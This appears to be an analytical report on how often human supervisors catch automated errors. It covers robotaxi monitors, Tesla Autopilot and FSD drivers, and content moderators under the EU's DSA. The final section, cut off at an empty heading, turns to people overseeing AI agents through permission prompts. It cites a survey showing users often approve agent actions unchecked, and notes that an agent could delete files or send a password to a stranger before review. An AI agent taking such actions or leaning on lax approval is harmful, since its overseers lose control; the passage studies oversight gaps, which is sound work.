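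The public figures are too vague for a comparison of crash rates with and without monitors, which might show how much difference the monitors made. Fortune (2026) estimated one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. In July 2026, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). At Fortune's rate, they would have had six or seven crashes over that distance. But most of the 17 crashes with monitors were minor scrapes and bumps, so Tesla could have had several more like them without calling any of them notable.

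By August 2026, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

### The end of disengagement reports

California abolished disengagement reports when it adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV said it dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some commenters on the draft rules had argued that reporting routine takeovers was a burden and hid the safety problems that mattered.

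California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new requirements, which focus on specific events. Companies must report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the software from driving reliably. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. During testing, they must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). They must also report crashes and total mileage. All of these requirements except the braking rule also apply to commercial fleets, which never had to file disengagement reports.

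The DMV is right that the old count was a poor measure of safety. The new data will cover many more cars, but they may be even less useful than the old count for measuring how often test drivers catch errors. In Tempe, the software was working as designed when it failed to predict the woman's path, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. If the operator had looked up and braked in time, it is doubtful that California's new definition of a system failure would have covered the takeover. The hard-braking rule applies while the car is driving itself, so it might not have covered the operator's braking either. A test driver's most valuable interventions could therefore go unreported. Requiring companies to report each safety-related takeover and its simulated outcome would have kept these interventions in the data, though the public would still have had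 to trust each company's simulator.

Critics of the industry also lose a statistic they have used. Shortly before the change, Consumer Watchdog cited Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement to argue that Uber's planned robotaxi service, which relies on Nuro's technology, was not ready. The number was a weak basis for ranking Nuro against Waymo or Zoox, but the reports also showed that Nuro's disengagements had more than doubled in a year while its mileage fell by a quarter, which gave outsiders good reason to ask why.

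## Ordinary drivers supervising driver assistance

Millions of private owners now supervise self-steering cars much as test drivers do, but without their training or a manager. The car steers, controls its speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver watches the road and must take over at once if something goes wrong. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (complete). This arrangement is Level 2, the highest level at which the driver must supervise constantly.

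Much of the public evidence concerns Tesla's two Level 2 systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, states the legal position in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025): the driver "remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle".

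### How much time the driver has

At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), a driver who needs three seconds to respond covers 90 metres before doing anything. Stopping then takes further distance. If *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *a* the rate of braking, the total is:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 64 metres while braking. The driver therefore needs about 154 metres in total to stop for a stationary obstacle, or just over five seconds of travel at the original speed. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs about 109 metres, or 3.6 seconds.

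Warnings help drivers respond quickly. In one simulator experiment, drivers who got a warning five or seven seconds before an obstacle could take over within a couple of seconds. Those warned seven seconds ahead braked less abruptly and had more time to check their blind spots. But a Level 2 system can't warn the driver about an obstacle it has failed to detect.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study in which the system failed in bends without warning. The upper limit for drivers' steering reaction time was 1.74 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 52 metres in that time, far enough to leave the lane. The researchers concluded that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise the danger unaided.

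Reaction time also measures only part of the problem. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises earlier research showing that people who supervise for long periods lose track of the traffic and of what the car is doing, and need time to catch up. They may then drive clumsily for the first few seconds. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment in which drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering swerved further and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along.

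### Watching an obstacle and hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers who keep their eyes on the road will step in when they need to. The researchers worked at Volvo Cars and recruited 106 of its employees, excluding test drivers and anyone who worked on driving automation. Each participant supervised a car that drove itself behind another vehicle on a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved around either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car, leaving the participant about three seconds to react. Participants could also glimpse the obstacle through a bend 14 seconds before they reached it.

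In the first of three experiments, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. In the other two it did nothing, so the participant had to brake or steer.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | Short | None | None (the car braked) |
| Second | 16 | Manual explaining the car's limits | To watch the road | 5 (31%) |
| Third, group one | 30 | Training with videos of risky situations | To watch the road | 7 (23%) |
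| Third, group two | 30 | The same training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

Of the 76 drivers who had to act, 21 hit the obstacle, so the interception rate was 72%, with a 95% range of about 61% to 81%. An earlier fault didn't make drivers noticeably more careful. In the second experiment, the car also drifted slowly into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct the drift, and nearly a third of the 16 then hit the bag.

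Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers seeing the obstacle but wrongly expecting the car to deal with it. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the rest. However, the drivers who crashed gave their ratings afterwards, and may have reported high trust to explain why they had not braked.

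Inattention probably contributed too. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Nobody drove the course by hand, so the experiments can't show how many of the 21 would have crashed without automation.

The 72% could be too low for real roads, because a researcher sat in the car as a backup safety driver, the track had no other traffic, and some participants thought hitting the target would probably be harmless. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene. But the figure could also be too high. These drivers had only half an hour to come to trust the car, whereas an owner may have months of uneventful trips. Victor and colleagues had also told them in advance that supervising was their job, and most had just spent half an hour with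 a system that reminded them whenever they looked away.

### What reminders change

Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is paying attention, by sensing hands on the wheel or tracking the eyes with a camera. In the Volvo experiments, a researcher in the back seat took the place of the camera system, watching video of the driver's face and triggering messages according to fixed rules. In the second experiment, a single glance away lasting more than 3.4 seconds triggered a message. After seven seconds, the driver got a stronger message and the car slowed gently.

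The reminders seem to have had a large effect on where drivers looked. In the first experiment, without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at least once. The longest lapse lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, and the typical share of glances away that lasted over two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7%. The second group also had fuller instructions, which may explain some of the improvement.

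There is no comparable evidence that the reminders prevented crashes, because in the only experiment without reminders, the car braked by itself two seconds before impact. Only one of the 30 drivers had started steering by then, so without the braking, more of them might well have crashed than in the later groups.

Asking drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with the reminder and seven of 30 without it. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. Seven of the nine who crashed with the reminder had their hands on the wheel before they hit the obstacle, which is good evidence that a wheel sensor alone can't detect whether a driver is ready to act.

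Wheel sensors can also cause unintended takeovers. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver said it was "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while trying to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel. Another described being locked out of the system after missing its prompts while listening to music or talking on the phone. Both events count as disengagements, but neither driver had caught an error.

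### MIT's count of takeovers

The most favourable evidence about drivers on real roads comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 study led by Lex Fridman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers recorded Tesla owners on their everyday trips and reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. They judged that 8,729 of these (46%) involved a "tricky situation", meaning a challenge on the road that the driver had to anticipate or respond to. The other 54% did not, so counting every disengagement would more than double the number of situations in which a driver might have prevented harm.

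*MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down 8,682 tricky situations. Drivers anticipated 90.6% of them and responded in time to another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and no driver missed a problem or responded slowly. The study concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", or enough attention to supervise the car safely.

Most of these events were not interceptions, so the apparent interception rate of 100% is misleading. When a driver switches Autopilot off before a difficult junction, it might have handled the junction without error. The timely responses are better candidates for caught errors, and there were about 390 of them (4.5% of 8,682).

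The sample also favours the drivers, because the researchers looked for tricky situations only among disengagements. They would have missed a case where Autopilot drifted towards the kerb and recovered while the driver was looking at a phone, because Autopilot would have stayed on.

The study was also too small to include many serious failures. Participants drove 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. Victor and colleagues cite a rate for Swedish cars of about one crash with a severe or fatal injury every 24 million miles. Even if Autopilot drivers had such crashes ten times as often, the study would have had less than a 5% chance of recording one. Perfect supervision over that distance is therefore weak evidence of how drivers would handle rare emergencies, in which they have had no recent practice and have no reason to expect trouble. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High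 “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* likewise argued that the results fell well short of settling the safety concerns about Autopilot, and criticised the study for avoiding the central human-factors questions.

In later work from the same project, MIT researchers analysed where drivers looked before and after 290 driver-initiated takeovers. According to InsideEVs, drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and fewer of their glances had to do with driving. This is a reason to doubt that owners supervise Autopilot as closely as they watch the road when driving themselves. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a driver may look away on an empty stretch and still be ready at the next junction.

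### The regulator's crash analysis

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators excluded 414 of them for reasons such as poor data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 542, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

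For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 crashes the driver had at least five seconds to react. That is roughly enough time to stop from 30 metres per second even with a slow three-second response, so most of these crashes should have been avoidable. The 50 crashes with less time are harder to judge. At that speed, a driver who took three seconds to respond could not have stopped in time, but one who responded sooner might have, and steering or partial braking could have made the impact less severe.

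In 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers did not brake until the last second, if at all, and 78% did not steer until then, so at least 60% did neither before the last second. In March 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot traveling at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

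When NHTSA investigated Teslas that had run into emergency vehicles, it found that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel and had met the attention requirements that Tesla's software imposed at the time (Fortune, 2022). The emergency vehicles should have been visible for eight seconds on average. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful.

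Some drivers crashed because they had taken over the steering without knowing it. In 55 cases the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds. NHTSA also found that Tesla's Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and switched its steering off if the driver persisted. This design discouraged the routine interventions that keep a supervisor involved. Competing systems paused and then resumed, so their drivers could correct a small error without losing the assistance.

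In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot because the system's controls might not keep drivers attentive enough. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April and opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

### Why crashes alone can't give a rate

Drivers who brake in time usually don't crash, so the 82% leaves out most successful interventions, as do Tesla's robotaxi crash reports. The figure is therefore not the share of drivers who fail to brake in time when Autopilot makes a mistake.

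Suppose 100 drivers crash while using Autopilot, and 82 of them braked late or not at all. If Autopilot failed to respond to 10,000 hazards in total, drivers intercepted 99% of those failures. If it failed to respond to only 200, they intercepted 50%. Investigators would report the same 82% in either case. The crash analysis is strong evidence that supervision often fails when drivers have plenty of time to react, but it doesn't show how often supervision succeeds.

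The MIT study can't fill in the successful takeovers missing from the crash data, because its drivers covered different roads in different years and most of their takeovers were precautionary. A usable estimate would need counts of both crashes and takeovers that prevented a crash, from the same cars over the same miles, as in Waymo's Phoenix data.

Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla gets automatic crash reports when a car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and mostly when an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police, so Tesla probably gets no automatic report of most minor crashes. NHTSA also found severe Autopilot crashes that Tesla had missed.

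### Full Self-Driving under investigation

FSD handles more of the driving than Autopilot, and NHTSA has asked whether drivers can realistically supervise it. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.9 million cars after it identified 58 incidents in which FSD had allegedly broken traffic laws. The incidents included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. The most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes.

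In some cases FSD apparently stopped at a red light and then set off again. A driver whose car has just stopped correctly has little reason to expect this. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car would travel nine metres in three seconds, which could easily put it in the path of crossing traffic. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

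The other 44 incidents ended without a crash. Some of those drivers may have stepped in and others may have been lucky, but the total depends on who chose to complain, so it doesn't measure how many errors drivers caught. Tesla's own records might be more complete, but they are hard to search. In January 2026, the company asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026).

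A second investigation concerns glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras that FSD relies on. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 to examine four crashes and upgraded it to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026. By then it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that its view was poor or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA (2026) planned to analyse six more possibly related incidents.

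Drivers can see fog or low sun, but not how badly it affects the cameras. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, how soon it then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. Those intervals would show how much the software's delays reduce the time drivers have to react.

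The letter also includes a request for monthly mileage on FSD, on Autopilot and in manual driving. This would help NHTSA compare crash rates, which are in dispute. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. But even accurate crash rates would describe the car and driver together, so FSD could have a low rate because it makes few errors or because its drivers catch many.

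Some driver-assistance errors do not need quick correction by the driver. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly for no apparent reason, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Taking over from the software also does not always prevent harm. The same month, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver had overridden the software in a crash that killed someone.

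In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three fatal crashes in which federal filings listed one of the two systems as engaged. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the filings include crashes in which the driver took over too late. Tesla redacts parts of its reports, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the driver did.

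One of these reports concerns a Tesla that ran a stop sign in New Jersey in July 2025 and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local news coverage did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla had told NHTSA that the system was "Verified Engaged", according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also said it had the car's event data, the kind of record NHTSA used to establish when Autopilot drivers had braked or steered.

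## Human review of automated content moderation

Content moderators check social media posts against a platform's rules, but they see only the posts that software or other users flag. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. These reports cover billions of decisions but do not include the share of automated errors that human reviewers catch before they cause harm.

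### How a post reaches a reviewer

A classifier, which is software trained on past decisions, scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The system automatically removes posts that score above a high threshold, queues less certain cases for human review, and leaves the rest up. A person may still review a post left up if a user reports it.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes software that removes copies of known violations and orders the human review queue by severity, likelihood of a violation and how fast a post is spreading. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Automation accounted for 99% of spam removals but only 11% of removals for violence and incitement, where context matters more.

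Software can also take posts out of the review queue. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses language models to do this when it is sure a post breaks no rule. If a model is wrong, reviewers lose the chance to catch the error.

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions about posts. It makes 900,000 of them automatically, and 2% of those are wrong. It sends the other 100,000 to reviewers with a provisional AI verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time. The reviewers correct 80% of those errors.

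| Route | Decisions | AI errors | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 900,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Reviewed | 100,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 38,000 | 16,000 |

Reviewers catch 16,000 of the 38,000 errors, an interception rate of 42%, although the platform could truthfully say that they catch 80% of the errors they see. Perfect reviewers would raise the rate only to 53%, because 18,000 of the errors never reach a reviewer.

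A longer queue raises that limit, but the AI is less likely to be wrong about each added post. Suppose the platform also sends reviewers the next 100,000 most doubtful cases, and the AI is wrong in 6% of them. The queue then contains 26,000 errors. If reviewers still catch 80%, they will stop 20,800, or 55% of all the AI's errors. But if the same staff have to work twice as fast and their catch rate falls to 60%, they will stop only 15,600, fewer than with the shorter queue.

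Reviewers can also change correct verdicts to wrong ones. In the original queue, they could do this to up to 20% of the correct verdicts before they added more errors than they removed. In the extra 100,000 cases, the limit is about 5%. This is a good reason to reserve human review for doubtful posts, even though many errors then go unreviewed.

### What platforms count as an error

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to follow the EU's standard template. The reports cover eight platforms in the second half of 2025 and include three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags.

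Together, the three measures imply how common violations were among the posts a platform used to calculate them. If *p* is that share, *q* is precision and *r* is recall, then:

*p* = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*)/*q*]

The term in square brackets is the number of errors (missed violations and false flags) per violating post. The last column below shows the results of applying this formula to the platforms' figures.

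| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Less than 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
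| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |

The platforms evidently measured different things, so ranking them by any of these columns would be a mistake. TikTok's figures fit a set of posts that nearly all broke the rules, while Facebook's fit a set in which so few did that a system that never flagged anything would be at least 99% accurate. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, perhaps because it averaged them in different ways.

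TikTok's figures also changed when the template did. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" for the first half of 2025 and reported 91.8% for the second half. The drop more likely reflects a new definition than a sudden decline in accuracy. In Social Media Today, TikTok described its 97.6% precision as the share of automated enforcement decisions "confirmed as correct".

TikTok reported removing about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, as in the previous half-year, TikTok took down about 2.3 million acceptable uploads before any moderator saw them.

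In a January 2025 blog post, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta then cut back automated enforcement of less serious rules, and said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta also expressed the result as fewer than one wrong removal per 1,000 pieces of content produced, which allows up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts, though it sounds far better than the precision figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook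 and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates its precision figures. People label a sample of the content that Meta acted against. Sometimes two people label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Any item that did not break Meta's policies counts as an error, whether software or a reviewer made the decision to act. If precision is 91%, the other 9% therefore includes both mistakes that software made alone and mistakes that people made or approved. It excludes every error that a reviewer stopped.

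Precision also excludes violating posts that stayed up. Meta tracks those with prevalence, an estimate of how common violating content is, but the estimate depends on how people label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity, graphic violence and bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same kinds of violations as the AI that enforces the rules, the estimate will leave some of them out.

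### Appeals and outside rulings

A reviewer can prevent harm by correcting an automated decision before the platform acts on it, whereas a successful appeal only repairs harm that has already happened, such as a shop losing its page for a weekend or a threat reaching its target. Meta took a median of only 0.9 hours to decide complaints about Facebook and Instagram, but the affected user first has to notice the decision and complain.

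Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' internal complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission. The error rate across all moderation decisions may differ, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show that these choices strongly affect the reversal rate.

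| Reason for removal | Items removed | Complaints | Restored after complaint | Restored, share of complaints | Restored, share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% | 1.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
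| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often as complaints about hateful conduct removals, yet Facebook restored the same share of removals in both categories. This is because people complained about roughly 3% of cybersecurity removals, compared with 21% of hateful conduct removals. These shares are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern removals from an earlier period.

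Complaints also leave many mistakes uncorrected. If 10% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals were wrong, roughly the worldwide error rate Meta reported later that year, about 2.4 million were mistakes. Facebook restored about a third of that number after complaints.

Meta's DSA report also includes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta treats this only as a rough indicator of accuracy, noting that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For unpaid content on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate for every language was above the combined 4.1%, probably because the combined figure also covers other actions, such as account removals, that Meta rarely reverses.

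Users who lose an appeal to the platform can go to an independent dispute settlement body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about content that platforms have removed and potentially violating content that they have left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). According to Courthouse News, the centre overturned 70% of more than 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

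These rulings are useful because someone outside the company judged the posts. But each case arose because a person reported a post, disagreed with the platform's decision and took the dispute further, which few people would do for an obviously harmless post. The gap between TikTok and YouTube could therefore reflect differences in moderation or in which users bring cases.

A favourable ruling doesn't guarantee a remedy. Dispute bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025, and 295 of them (60%) went against the company. Meta reports that it implemented the decisions in 32% of disputes.

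### When reviewers see a wrong AI verdict

Experiments on similar checking tasks give some idea of how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with different kinds of AI help. The study focused on cases where the AI's confidence in its own judgement was 62% or lower, the kind a moderation system would send to a person.

| Help from the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
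|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Showing people only the evidence that the AI had gathered made them more accurate when the AI was right and did not significantly change their accuracy when it was wrong. No other kind of help did this. The kinds that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong, so they did not raise accuracy overall.

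With evidence alone, these people gave the right answer in 64% of the cases the AI got wrong and a wrong answer in about 21% of the cases it got right. Moderators with the same rates would increase the number of errors in the worked example's queue, because they would correct 12,800 of the 20,000 wrong verdicts but overturn about 16,600 of the 80,000 correct ones. Their review would reduce errors only if more than about 24% of the AI's verdicts in the queue were wrong. That was probably true of the low-confidence cases in the experiment, but a platform can't assume it's true of its own queue.

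Fact-checking differs from moderation, where reviewers apply a company's rules and often know them well, but some of the pressures are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

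This finding matters for the design of moderation software. Meta's reviewers have to mark which policy a post breaks. If the software filled in the AI's choice and let the reviewer confirm it with one click, agreeing would be easier than disagreeing. Meta also uses reviewers' labels to train its classifiers, so accepting a wrong suggestion could help train the next version to make the same mistake.

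### Time, workload and staff cuts

The time a reviewer spends on each post limits how carefully they can check it. At 30 seconds per post, a reviewer can check 840 posts in a seven-hour day, so the 100,000 posts in the worked example would take one reviewer about 119 working days. If the queue doubled with the same staff, reviewers would have 15 seconds per post to finish in the same time.

Published figures give very little information about how fast moderators work. Meta's median of 0.9 hours for complaints measures the time to a decision, not how long anyone looked at the post. Its report describes psychological support for reviewers, who may see disturbing material, but contains no data on fatigue or on how accuracy changes with the number of posts reviewed.

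Removal counts are also a poor measure of workload. About 6.1 million of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026 were not fully automated, or about 13 per working day for each of its 3,738 EU moderators. This count omits the videos that moderators watch and decide to leave up, and a moderator could watch hundreds of those a day.

TikTok has cut its EU moderation staff by 41% since October 2024, when it had 6,354 moderators, although it added 64 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Meta said in its report for the third quarter of 2025 that newer AI models would require "less human review" in areas that are easy to automate, leaving people to concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult decisions.

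*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication on transparency, cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies and approach. Removing fewer posts usually means fewer wrong removals, but may also leave more violations up. Meta reported that the prevalence of violations stayed broadly stable over this period, apart from several increases that it mostly attributed to changes in how reviewers labelled samples.

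If better software halved the number of wrong automatic decisions, users could be better off even with fewer reviewers catching a smaller share of the remaining errors. Meta found in one test that its latest language models detected fake celebrity accounts better than its existing automation and human reviewers did. It also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. These are the company's own results on tasks where software has an advantage, so they are weaker evidence about threats or hateful conduct, where meaning often depends on who is speaking to whom.

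Staff cuts can also leave gaps in particular languages. In the first half of 2025, Meta had 343 reviewers for Italian, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. It also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content that needs no language skills, such as nudity. Automated decisions on Irish content had an overturn rate of 6.3%, one of the lowest. The software may make few mistakes in Irish, or too few people may be able to recognise them.

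### What would produce an interception rate

To calculate an interception rate, a platform would need random samples from every route a post can take, including automatic removals, the review queue and posts that nobody checked. Independent labellers would then decide which of the AI's verdicts were wrong. For queued posts, the platform would also have to save the AI's pre-review verdict and compare it with the reviewer's decision. Violations are rare among unchecked posts, so it would make sense to sample more heavily from those the AI scored as more likely to break the rules, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

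Meta probably has much of this information. It says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its reviewers, and tests reviewers after their initial training. Meta could provide the two rates for the queue by publishing how often reviewers corrected a wrong AI verdict and how often they changed a correct one.

A platform could also test its reviewers by planting posts with known answers in their queue. This would measure the 80% in the worked example but not the 42%, which also depends on errors that bypass the queue. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) used a related design with 450 people who reported illegal content through a mock social media interface. The researchers gave them correct or incorrect AI help and compared their accuracy in the two conditions. Platforms could run the same comparison with their own moderators.

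Measuring how often human reviewers catch errors would take more than a few extra columns in the EU's public data. Besides the half-yearly reports, platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a central database. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million of these records, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. But the records do not reliably show whether a person was involved. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation but recorded making them on the day the posts appeared, a combination the researchers considered implausible.

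The European Commission discussed these inconsistencies with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. Consistent records would at least show how many decisions a person could have influenced. The template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) already requires platforms to count how many complaints led them to uphold, partly reverse or fully reverse a decision. If platforms also counted the AI verdicts that reviewers upheld or reversed before the platform acted, with an audited sample of each, they would provide the missing figures for the review queue.

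## People checking the work of AI agents

Someone overseeing an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of connected steps, whereas a content moderator judges one post at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might search the project's files, edit several of them, install a software package and run tests before it reports back.

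A person can check an AI agent's work at two points. Before an action runs, the agent can show a permission prompt, which the person approves or rejects. This lets the person stop an action before it does any damage, but they see only one step and may not know where it leads. When the agent has finished, the person can review the whole result, such as the changed code, but by then the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a password to a stranger.

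People who review an AI agent's code carefully are often careless when approving its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 coding agent users. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely.

### What approval rates show

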